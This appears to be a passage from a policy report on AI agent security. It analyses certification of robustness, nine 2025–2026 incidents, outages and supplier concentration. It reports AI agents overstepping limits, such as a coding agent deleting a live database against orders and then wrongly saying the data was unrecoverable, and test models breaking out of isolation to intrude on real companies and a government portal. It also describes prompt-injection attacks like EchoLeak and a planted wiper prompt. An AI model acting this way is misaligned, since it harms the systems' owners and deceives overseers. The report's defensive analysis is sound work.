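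This suits the payslip reader quite well. A supplier can state which changes to a scan the classifier must withstand, measure its normal accuracy, and decide how large a drop is tolerable. The series is less useful for an agent that takes instructions from text, because the hard part is anticipating what an attacker will write.

The draft European standard prEN 18282 starts from the attacker and addresses how much testers should assume the attacker knows. Given the MELON result, that is probably the most valuable question a standard can settle. Neither text seems to set a general pass mark.

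Other attempts to turn Article 15 into a checklist also leave robustness to attack unmeasured. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) break the Act's requirements into checks and label each one a control, which concerns procedures, or a test, which concerns the system's behaviour. Their only check for robustness to attacks is whether anyone conducts adversarial testing to uncover vulnerabilities. They label it a test, but an inspector could tick the box without knowing how many attacks succeeded.

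### Certify a level, or certify the test

Supporters of certifying AI robustness can point to how safes are rated. In the US, the testing company UL rates some safes by how long they withstand skilled testers with specified tools. A TL-30 safe, for example, resists for 30 minutes of working time. The rating doesn't guarantee that a safe is unbreakable, but buyers can compare ratings and insurers can require them. An AI rating could work similarly, for example "no diverted payment in 10,000 attempts by testers who knew the defences". Without such ratings, a supplier that cuts attackers' success rate from 5% to 0.5% gets little reward.

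Some evidence suggests that robustness could be measured well enough at least to rank models. Although Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating their attack success rates as a measure of security in real use, the order of the models stayed largely the same throughout the competition. Systems that face the same attackers at the same time can be compared with reasonable confidence, even if their rates elsewhere are unknown.

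The comparison with safes fails in two ways. A burglar who has opened one safe still needs half an hour for the next, but a fraudster can send a successful letter to forty offices with no extra work. Drills also improve slowly, whereas the Opus 5 result more than doubled after an update to the test. Separately, suppliers may train their models on the test to reach a published level, until the score reflects little besides that training.

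The alternative is to certify that somebody competent tried hard to break the system. This is closer to what the evidence can support, since a test can only "*fail to prove that the defense is broken*", as Nasr and colleagues put it. The checklist by Buscemi and colleagues shows the weakness of this approach. If the certificate covers only the testing, an agent that failed badly could still earn one because the testing was thorough.

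Adding a condition about harm can meet that objection. Any attack that works in the test must either stop working after a design change or do no more damage than the office has agreed to accept. A letter that makes the agent draft a silly reply might be tolerable, but one that makes it redirect rent without sending a confirmation to the old address would block the certificate, even if it was the only success in 10,000 attempts.

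A certified level of robustness still makes sense for parts of the system. The supplier can certify the payslip reader against small changes to a scan, and it can show by inspecting ordinary code that the agent's account cannot write to the income field. For the agent as a whole, a certificate of competent testing is more honest at present, if it states the version, the date, the number of attempts, what the testers knew and which attacks succeeded.

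Such a certificate would be expensive to keep current if the supplier releases a new version every month. A reasonable compromise is to rerun the known attacks on every release and hire people for a full adaptive test once a year and whenever the underlying model or the agent's permissions change. Rerunning known attacks is cheap and catches old weaknesses that have come back. Between full tests, the office would be relying on a result for a slightly different version of the product from the one it is using.

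## Would ordinary security controls have stopped the known incidents?

Ordinary security controls would probably have prevented six of nine public AI incidents from 2025 and 2026. Testing can't yet certify that an agent will resist attack, but these incidents show whether the trouble came from the model or from the software and accounts around it.

An "ordinary" control is one that security staff used long before language models, such as limiting what an account can do, cutting a test machine off from the internet, or reviewing code before release. "Prevented" means the harm would not have happened even if the model had still misbehaved. Three of the nine cases involve public bodies and six involve companies, which publish most of the detailed accounts.

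### Stolen tokens and a tampered extension

Salesloft, a sales software company, owns Drift, an AI chatbot that businesses use to talk to customers. Drift connects to those businesses' other systems, such as their customer records at Salesforce, with OAuth tokens, digital keys that let one program access another without a password. The Record reported that an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on the code-hosting site GitHub from March to June 2025 and added a guest user. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud systems and stole the tokens.

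From 8 to 18 August, the thief used the stolen tokens to copy large amounts of data from Drift users' Salesforce accounts (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). The thief then searched the data for more passwords and keys. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August.

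The intruder does not seem to have fooled Salesloft's chatbot, and stealing the same tokens from any other program would have exposed the same data. An alert about the guest user added to Salesloft's GitHub account might have exposed the intruder months earlier, and tokens that gave access to fewer records would have limited the theft. Some doubt remains because, as CyberScoop noted in September 2025, Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

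Amazon Q is a coding assistant that programmers can install as an extension to a code editor. According to Amazon's cloud business (AWS, 2025), an outsider obtained an access token for the extension's public code repository in July 2025 and added malicious code, which Amazon's release process automatically included in the next version. The code contained a prompt meant to make the assistant wipe data, but a syntax error kept it from running. AWS found no changes to customers' systems.

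SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) dates the tampered version's release to 17 July and reports over 964,000 total installations of the extension, though this is not the number of people who received that version. TechRepublic's *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* reported that Amazon publicly acknowledged the problem on 23 July and that the intruder had intended the tampering as a warning about weak security.

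Someone who can insert a prompt into an official release can also insert conventional destructive code, so the weakness was not specific to AI, although the use of a prompt made it look that way. Tighter permissions on the token, or a person checking changes before release, would have stopped either kind of attack. Amazon's users escaped harm by luck, because the intruder made a typing or coding mistake.

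### The email that could make Copilot leak files

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft that an outsider could send an employee one email and make Copilot leak confidential data, without the employee clicking on anything. They called the vulnerability EchoLeak. Microsoft fixed it in May and announced it in June. The company reported no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

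EchoLeak is the only one of the nine cases whose main cause was an AI-specific vulnerability, but it also depended on more familiar weaknesses. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe how two of Microsoft's filters missed parts of the attack and how a trusted Microsoft service could then carry the data outside. They match each step to existing controls in NIST's catalogue, including least privilege.

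That matching makes EchoLeak look more preventable than it was. Input validation, one of the controls, would have meant recognising a hostile email written as normal business English. Microsoft already had a filter for that, and it failed. Controlling outgoing traffic is more promising, since a compromised Copilot can do little damage if the data can't leave. Microsoft had a list of approved destinations, but one of them would fetch pages from anywhere. A better list would have stopped this attack, but Microsoft had overlooked the gap, so EchoLeak counts as doubtful.

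### A deleted database and twenty visa forms

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent also wrongly told him that he could not get the data back. Lemkin discovered the deletion quickly and recovered the records.

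No attacker was involved when Replit's agent deleted the database, even though Lemkin had told it to change nothing. His order was only text for the model to process, but giving the agent an account without permission to delete the database would have blocked the command. After the incident, Replit began automatically separating the databases its agent works on from live ones, as software companies have done with test and live data for decades.

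In an incident with a similar cause, an Anthropic model filed 20 visa applications on the State Department's live website. The department never processed them. A network rule that allowed the practice site and blocked the live one would have prevented the filings.

### AI companies' models in other people's systems

The most serious cases of 2026 happened while AI companies were testing their own models. Anthropic gave Claude "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a mock network and find a hidden piece of text. The prompts said Claude had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

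Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three intrusions that the company found:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it in about an hour, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems.
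- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth intrusion, carried out in January 2026 by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The four count as one case here because they came from the same partner's exercises and the same kind of misconfiguration.

Ordinary security controls were missing both in the tests and at some of the victims. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had checked that the test machines were offline, and nobody was watching the logs as the tests ran. Some of the victims had weak passwords or pages that required no login. Anthropic believes the intrusions would not have happened if the isolation had worked.

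But better isolation would not have changed the models' behaviour. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. By September it had revised that view, having found that the models tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

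OpenAI's models escaped a test environment that was meant to be sealed by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models.

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar sees this mainly as a containment failure and argues that long-standing security fundamentals still decide the outcome. That is partly true. Nobody can patch an unknown vulnerability, but a test network with no route out would have contained the models. But test environments often need some outside software, and according to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the route to the internet ran through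 a dependency that OpenAI had allowed. A normal, competently run security programme probably would not have closed that route.

The Medicare case began when OpenAI asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicines in Australia. On 19 June 2026, after failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's later explanation that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through its public interface, without an account or password.

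The agent read program files and settings, took public and non-public files, and created a small test file on the server. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached personal information, and that the Australian government had found none by late September. Letting strangers run commands on a public server is an old kind of flaw that security testers routinely look for. Services Australia would probably have prevented the breach if it had found the flaw first. OpenAI could also have limited which requests the agent could send, since reading published statistics doesn't require running commands on the server.

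In the last case, the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, unlike in the other tests of Claude. Limiting the model to a short list of permitted sites might have prevented these actions, but could also have defeated the purpose of the test.

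### Six out of nine

In the table, "mixture" means that an agent took an uninstructed action and an ordinary security failing let it do harm.

| Case | Main cause | Missing or faulty control | Would an ordinary control have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Ordinary security failing | Alerts on new users; tokens with narrower access | Probably |
| Amazon Q, 2025 | Ordinary security failing | Limited token permissions; review before release | Yes |
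| EchoLeak, 2025 | AI-specific vulnerability | A reliable block on outgoing data | Doubtful |
| Replit, 2025 | Uninstructed action | Separate live database; no permission to delete | Yes |
| State Department visa forms, 2026 | Uninstructed action | A block on the live website | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute test, 2026 | Uninstructed action | A list of permitted sites | Doubtful |
| Anthropic's four test intrusions, 2026 | Mixture | Working isolation; stronger passwords at the targets | Yes |
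| Hugging Face, 2026 | Mixture | Isolation with no route out | Doubtful |
| Medicare portal, 2026 | Mixture | A securely built public server; limits on the agent's requests | Probably |

The total of six includes two "probably" cases. Excluding both leaves four out of nine, which is less than half, while adding the doubtful cases to the six gives all nine. Counting Anthropic's four intrusions separately gives nine out of twelve, and leaving out EchoLeak and Amazon Q, neither of which has a known victim, gives five out of seven.

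Changing a case's main cause does not necessarily change whether ordinary controls would have stopped it. Anthropic's own reassessment is a good reason to move its intrusions from "mixture" to "uninstructed action", but working isolation would have stopped them either way. It would also have stopped Replit's agent from deleting the database, regardless of why the agent sent the command.

This is good evidence that securing AI extends ordinary cybersecurity. It also supports limiting what agents can reach, because most of the missing controls are limits of that kind. All six preventable cases could have been stopped without making the model harder to fool.

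A competent organisation would clearly have had separate live databases, code review and offline test machines before the incidents, so identifying these controls does not depend on hindsight.

The bigger problem may be controls that exist but don't work. Microsoft had a list of approved destinations, and both Anthropic and OpenAI intended to isolate their test machines. An auditor who asked Anthropic in June 2026 whether its capture-the-flag exercises ran offline would have received an honest "yes", but would have learned more by trying to open a website from one of the machines. The benefits office's auditor, who already tries to open forbidden files from the agent's account, should also try to reach outside sites, and repeat both tests after each update.

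### How long it took anyone to notice

| Case | Time to detection |
|---|---|
| Replit | About a day |
| Hugging Face | Up to two and a half days for Hugging Face to cut off access; eight days for OpenAI to notice |
| Amazon Q | Up to six days after release |
| Salesloft Drift | Up to 12 days after the data theft began; about five months after the first intrusion |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days for OpenAI; 88 days for Services Australia to confirm the vulnerability |
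| Anthropic's four test intrusions | About seven months for the oldest |

EchoLeak is not in this table because researchers found it before any known attack. Published accounts of the visa applications and the UK test show more clearly when the incidents became public than when anyone first noticed them.

Among the organisations whose systems were entered by an AI company's model, Hugging Face did best. It caught the intrusion with the help of its own AI tools and disclosed it on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its side only on 19 July and informed Hugging Face the next day. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in its first disclosure, and neither had noticed anything.

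OpenAI was responsible for most of the 88-day delay in the Medicare case. It had documented the breach internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of agent runs. It then took another 29 days to email Services Australia, using an inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff there saw the message about 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, five days after the email arrived. The agency was also slow to tell the rest of the government. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

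Ax Sharma of Manifold Security, quoted by Coker, says organisations should assume they cannot see what their agents are doing unless they monitor them as they run. Anthropic's experiments suggest that the type of monitoring matters too. Anthropic ran new monitoring software on the records of its first three incidents. A monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because it accepted the model's statement that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour.

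An ordinary network log records a connection to an outside address regardless of what the model has written about it. The benefits office could set an alarm for any connection from its agent to a site outside a short list of approved sites.

### Incidents that never reach a list

Nine cases are too few to support a percentage, and they are not a random sample. Several are public only because AI companies keep detailed records of their tests and searched them for problems after the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that had led to intrusions, or about one in 23,500. That review missed a set of records containing the fourth incident. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no further cases as serious as the four.

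A benefits office has nothing like this archive. If a hidden line in a letter led the office's AI agent to enter a false address, the file would show a routine change of address, and the office might record the loss as ordinary fraud or never discover it. By contrast, a stolen password leaves traces that investigators have long known how to interpret. Successful prompt injections are therefore probably under-represented among known incidents, and the figure of six out of nine may overstate how much ordinary controls can prevent.

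Publicity distorts the record in the other direction by making research findings look like attacks. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration", but they also write that its private disclosure prevented harm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that ShadowLeak, a similar weakness in ChatGPT's research agent, was also a finding with no known campaign against victims. In July 2026, Constantin's *AI agent security* reported "four July attacks" on agents, all of them the work of research teams.

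Assessors can disagree even about the severity of a single flaw. Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

Some reports come from companies that sell a remedy. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find a settings file, read far more of the computer's settings than it needed, and exposed live passwords. No attacker was involved. It would be a useful tenth case, and another in which tighter access controls would have helped, but the account relies on a security vendor.

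Lists also differ in what they count as an AI incident. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) covers a case in which an agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a vulnerability and reached personal data. The agent was the attacker's tool, so the case is not among the nine, though a regulator counting "AI breaches" could reasonably include it. The same applies to the intrusions into government and critical infrastructure that prompted CISA to call for tighter access controls in December 2026 (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*).

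The large incident databases cover more than security failures. The AI Incident Database, which depends on public reports and submissions, also includes deepfakes and self-driving car crashes. Stanford University's AI Index used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before. The OECD's separate monitor collects news stories automatically, so its totals depend partly on what journalists choose to cover. A rising total in either source could mean more failures, more AI in use or more reporting, and it does not show which controls were missing.

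IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* comes closer to answering that question. It surveyed 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach. 13% of them reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of that group lacked proper access controls for AI. This agrees with the pattern in the nine cases, but IBM sells security services. The figure also doesn't prove that the missing controls caused the breaches, because organisations without an AI breach may have lacked them just as often.

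Incident lists also leave out the occasions when a control worked. If the benefits agent tries to open the folder with the maintenance password and the system blocks it, nobody outside the office will probably hear about it. The UK government wants near misses reported as well as serious incidents (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). Those reports would make it possible to compare controls that worked with controls that failed.

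## Does dependence on AI turn one failure into many?

The thief who took Salesloft's tokens could copy data from hundreds of organisations because they had all connected the same chatbot to their customer records. AI services can spread other kinds of failure in a similar way. In the best-documented cases of 2025 and 2026, single faults at cloud and AI companies interrupted work at many organisations, each time for less than a day. A government order caused a longer interruption, which lasted 19 days.

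Organisations that rely on the same model or cloud service all lose it when it fails, and an attack that works on one of them will probably work on the rest. A failure can do more harm when the AI is an agent with authority to act than when it is a chatbot answering questions, because the agent may leave a job half done. Failures also become harder to recover from the longer AI does the work, because fewer people are still able to take over.

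### How much of the use is core work

The most detailed official figures come from finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth survey in a series, carried out with the FCA. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 responding firms used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The years are hard to compare because the survey's scope and respondents changed.

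"Using AI" can mean a trial in one department or a system the firm could not operate without. To separate these, the survey asked firms which of their AI systems were highly material to them. Firms put about 7% in that group, compared with 16% in 2024. The number of such systems still rose, as Wraight notes, so firms must have added less important systems much faster. Use is also uneven across firms. Ten firms accounted for 43% of all the systems, while almost half had ten systems or fewer.

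The 105 firms that completed the full survey also described what they let their agents do.

| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act alone, except where certain actions need human approval | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

No more than 9% of firms expected to use agents within a year for trading, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), which cited the Financial Times. So people still make most of the decisions that move money in UK finance. The benefits office's original agent, which changed addresses without anyone's approval, had more authority than most of these firms would give an agent.

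That authority matters even in a simple outage. Tauschek points out in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* that one failed request from a long-running agent can interrupt several minutes' work and leave some changes partly completed. Even after a short outage, the benefits office would have to check its unfinished letters before restarting the agent.

Figures for other sectors are less useful for judging how essential the systems are. The US Defense Health Agency, which runs military hospitals and clinics, listed more than 400 AI projects in its first annual report on the subject, ranging from clinical care to administration, according to *Defense Health Agency reports widespread AI adoption* (Dille, 2026). But a count of projects doesn't distinguish a trial on one ward from a system that every clinic needs. For infrastructure, Pendleton and colleagues write that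 AI is becoming essential to managing the power grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. That is a judgement about a trend. To learn which services would stop if their AI systems failed tomorrow, a supervisor would have to ask the utilities, as the Bank and the FCA asked financial firms.

### A few suppliers behind many systems

The three largest suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that UK financial firms reported in 2026. In the 2024 survey, as CMS's *BoE/FCA* summarised, the top three made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of model providers and 33% of data providers. These percentages are based on the number of relationships, not how much computing each firm buys, so they are only a rough guide to how much would stop if one supplier failed.

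The market for models looks less concentrated than the market for cloud services, but model developers also need data centres to run their models. Anthropic rents a data centre called Colossus 1 from SpaceX, whose Grok models compete with Claude, for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, drawing on a Bloomberg report). A customer who bought Grok as a backup for Claude might not realise that SpaceX also supplies computing power to Anthropic.

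Most customers would find it hard to check the AI systems they get from outside suppliers. Only 24% of the surveyed firms reported deep knowledge of these systems, compared with 77% for systems they built themselves, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, warned that when thousands of firms use the same providers, "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system".

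Several failures have already led to others, and not only in finance. Most details in the table come from Tauschek, and the reported causes of the Grok and ChatGPT outages come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

| Date | Service | What happened | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Google Cloud | A policy update with blank fields spread worldwide within seconds and triggered a software defect | About 3 hours |
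| June 2025 | Cloudflare | Several services failed because they stored data with a supplier that the Google outage affected | 2 hours 28 minutes |
| October 2025 | AWS | A fault in one region's internet address records spread to other Amazon services and disrupted ChatGPT, Slack and Snapchat | Over 14 hours |
| November 2025 | Cloudflare | An oversized file went out to the whole network and crashed its traffic software | Just over 3 hours; almost 6 to full recovery |
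| 3 September 2026 | Claude | An "infrastructure issue" caused errors across several models | Almost 3 hours |
| 3 September 2026 | Grok | A data centre in Memphis failed | About 3½ hours |
| 3 September 2026 | ChatGPT | A routing error kept some users out | 34 minutes to the first fix; about 2 hours in all |

Google and Cloudflare have data centres around the world, which protects their customers against a fire or power cut in one of them. This did not help here, because the companies' own software delivered the fault to every site.

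The overlap on 3 September is harder to explain. SpaceX apologised to its "impacted compute partners" after the Memphis failure. Colossus 1 is in Memphis, so the failure may well have contributed to Claude's problems, but none of the companies has confirmed a common cause. OpenAI's routing error began more than an hour after the other two outages and looks like a separate fault.

Tauschek suggests that one failure may also lead to another when users and automatic retries move from the failed service to its competitors. If two equally large services each run at 60% of capacity and one fails, demand on the other jumps to 120% of its capacity, and it may fail too. The Dubai Financial Services Authority paper warns more generally that steps which protect one institution can amplify disruption when many institutions take them at once. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service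 Outages* observes that, for the people affected, separate failures within the same few hours cause much the same trouble as a shared one.

### Ninety-six hours a year

The benefits office can estimate its own exposure with some simple arithmetic. Suppose its agent needs the office's case-file system, which works 99.9% of the time, the agent supplier's software, at 99.5%, and a model, also at 99.5%. The agent works only when all three do. If their failures are unrelated, it is available for

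0.999 × 0.995 × 0.995 ≈ 0.989

or 98.9% of the time. The remaining 1.1% comes to 96 hours a year, although no single part is down for more than 44. The assumed 99.5% is realistic for a model. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives the companies' own figures for a 90-day period as 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude's website, or about 8 and 13 hours of downtime.

Adding a second model provider reduces downtime, but much less if both providers run on the same cloud. If two providers are each up 99.5% of the time and fail independently, both are down only 0.0025% of the time (0.005 × 0.005), which leaves the office without a model for about 13 minutes a year. If both run on a cloud that is itself up only 99.8% of the time, the office is without a model for at least 17½ hours a year, about 80 times as long.

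| Arrangement | Availability of a model | Agent's downtime in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One provider | 99.5% | 96 hours |
| Two independent providers | 99.9975% | 53 hours |
| Two providers on one cloud | At most 99.8% | At least 70 hours |

Even with two independent providers, the agent is down for 53 hours, and the supplier's own software causes most of that downtime. A third model would waste money. The office should ask its supplier for better software, or at least for a way to reach the case files without it.

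Multiplying 0.005 by 0.005 is justified only if the failures are unrelated, and the incidents on 3 September give some reason to doubt that. Three unrelated services with 99.5% availability would all be down together for about four seconds a year on average. The incidents affecting Claude, Grok and ChatGPT overlapped for at least half an hour, and unrelated failures would take about five hundred years to accumulate that much overlap. This comparison exaggerates a little, since the services were returning errors to some users rather than failing completely. Busy weekday mornings may also strain every provider at once, even without shared equipment, but that would still be a common cause, and supplier contracts would not reveal it.

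### Nineteen days without two models

Averages calculated from outages also do not account for the possibility that somebody switches a model off. On 12 June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it gave any foreign national access to either of its two most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. In *The US Just Switched Off Anthropic's Frontier Model*, Patience (2026) describes this as the first time a government had taken a commercially deployed frontier model offline in real time on national security grounds.

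Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the US, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government worried that the models could exploit security weaknesses. Anthropic believed the order's immediate trigger was a report of a jailbreak, which it considered narrow. Access returned on 1 July.

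A model that is unavailable for 19 days in a year has an availability of at most 94.8% for that year. Those 19 days amount to 456 hours, nearly five times the downtime the office would expect from ordinary faults in all three parts of its system.

Most users had not had time to become dependent on Fable 5. It had been public for just three days, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order*, and Anthropic's older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. Security teams probably lost more. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month, and that many companies with access were using it to find vulnerabilities and test their defences.

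Their best-documented response was to protest. Within two days, more than a hundred executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google's parent, Alphabet, had written to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, asking them to lift the ban. There seems to be little public record of whether the teams went back to Opus 4.8, moved the work to another developer's model or waited. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, warned that such a blunt restriction could slow the fixing of flaws and push people towards less visible workarounds.

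The same letter would have been a harder test a year after Fable 5's release. A benefits office whose agent ran on the model would have been without it from a Friday evening through the next 12 working days. The clerks' fallback plan, which can last four weeks, could just about cover that. An older model from the same company would be quicker to arrange, if the office had already tested the agent with it.

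Patience thinks the episode strengthens the case for open-weight models, whose files an organisation can run on its own machines. Nobody can withdraw a copy that the office already has, although the office would have to run it and keep it secure. A second American supplier might offer less protection than it appears to, because Anthropic argues that the government's standard, applied consistently, would stop every new frontier model. Keeping an older open-weight model in reserve looks sensible for the office, since reading letters does not require the most capable model.

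### One weakness in forty offices

Suppose each of forty benefits offices has a 1% chance of losing its AI agent on any given day. If the agents fail independently, the chance that five or more fail on the same day is about 1 in 20,000. If all forty depend on one model and the failures come from that model, they all stop together on one day in a hundred. Each office loses its agent equally often in both cases, but with a shared model it cannot borrow clerks from the office next door, which needs them too.

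Unlike an outage, which everyone notices, a shared weakness can do damage while all forty agents appear to be working. If a fraudster's letter makes the agent redirect a €600 payment, the fraudster can collect €24,000 by sending it to all forty offices. Using different models would help, but perhaps less than the offices hope, because in Gray Swan's competition many attacks that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5 also worked against other models.

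The same fault can appear in many offices without any fraud. If the health ministry redesigns its medical certificate, forty copies of the same agent will probably misread it in the same way on the same morning. Offices often check their figures against a neighbour's, but that check would miss the error because the neighbour's figures would contain it too. A supervisor looking at all forty offices might conclude that sick leave had become shorter across the country.

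Systems can also go wrong together because they react to each other. In a simulation by Wharton business school researchers, described by ifeng, AI trading programs that never communicated could still arrive at a pattern that manipulated prices, only by responding to one another's trades. Programs that follow similar signals may also buy or sell at the same time, making market swings sharper.

Sharing a supplier also has advantages, however. One correction can reach all forty offices in a day, whereas forty separately built agents would need forty corrections, and some offices would never make theirs. A large supplier can also afford better engineers than a benefits office can. Concentration may well make failures rarer and quicker to repair, but also larger. That trade-off suits an office that can tolerate a few days of disruption, but the welfare minister has to plan for a failure that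 stops every office in the country from processing changes of address.

### Too few people, or too little practice

Organisations can lose the ability to take over from AI systems by employing fewer people. In October 2026, an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the AI loop "untenable" after staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

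The benefits office could reach that point without anyone deciding to remove human oversight. Its limited agent proposes 1,200 changes a day, and the office needs about seven clerks to spend two minutes on each. If the ministry cuts the team to four, the remaining clerks will have 72 seconds per change. They will either fall behind or start approving changes they haven't properly read, and the office will have lost three of the people it would need in an outage.

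Loss of skill is harder to document than loss of staff. Some of the best evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4% of patients, compared with 28.4% before the AI was introduced. The study was observational, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain part of the drop. The result is still worrying because the doctors were experienced specialists and the comparison covered only a few months before and after the AI's introduction.

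Staff also have to know when to step in. In the full UK survey, 94% of firms had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but DIGIT reports that only about half monitored their AI systems continuously or reviewed them periodically.

### Short outages, spare models and faster repairs

There is fairly strong evidence that organisations that can wait need not be alarmed. All the services that failed on 3 September were back within four hours. An outage of that length would delay about half a day's post at the benefits office and would not breach any of its limits. A hospital that used the same model to decide which emergency patients to see first could not wait that long, so supervisors should consider what a system does before they are reassured by its average uptime.

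Official incident logs look worse than the uptime figures. IsDown (2026), an outage-tracking company, counted 55 incidents at Anthropic in February 2026, averaging 307 minutes each, and 23 at OpenAI. Anthropic's incidents came to about 282 hours in a 672-hour month. Most involved higher error rates on particular models while the service as a whole kept running.

Higher error rates are a bigger problem for agents than for people chatting, who can simply ask a failed question again. If an agent makes 50 calls to a model in one job and each has a 2% chance of failing, it will finish without an error only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). Software that saves its progress and repeats only the failed call can fix most of this, as long as it doesn't repeat a payment.

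Many organisations already use models from more than one provider. Patience cites a survey by his firm, Futurum, in which the average was 3.3. But an organisation needs to prepare before it can rely on a second provider as a backup. Tauschek advises customers to test the second model and keep enough capacity under contract to make the switch. Preparation helped Netflix stay up in 2017, when a mistyped command took down much of Amazon's storage service, because its engineers had designed the system to cope with failed components.

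AI can also shorten a crisis. Hugging Face's AI tools helped it catch the intrusion by OpenAI's models, and executives protested in June because they wanted to use Mythos to find and fix flaws. If defenders fix weaknesses faster than attackers can exploit them, wider use of AI could make everyone safer.

UK financial firms do not expect that to be enough. Some 57% rate the present risk of attackers exploiting AI-related cyber threats at scale as high or severe, and 80% give that rating for the next one to three years. The June order also showed that AI-based defence adds another supplier that can fail. Security teams lost access to Mythos overnight, but the order did not affect attackers running open-weight models on private servers.

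## Do organisations need binding rules to secure their AI?

If forty benefits offices use agents built on the same model, none of them can fix a weakness in that model. An office can ask its supplier to act, and the supplier can ask the model's developer, but only a law can require either of them to do so. The table lists the main duties in six jurisdictions as of December 2026, including the EU's high-risk rules, which have a start date but do not apply yet. The last column gives the maximum fine. Where it shows both a sum and a share of worldwide turnover, the higher one normally applies.

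| Instrument | Who must comply | What it demands | In force | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, models with systemic risk | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Test models against attack, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, secure the model and its hardware | 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
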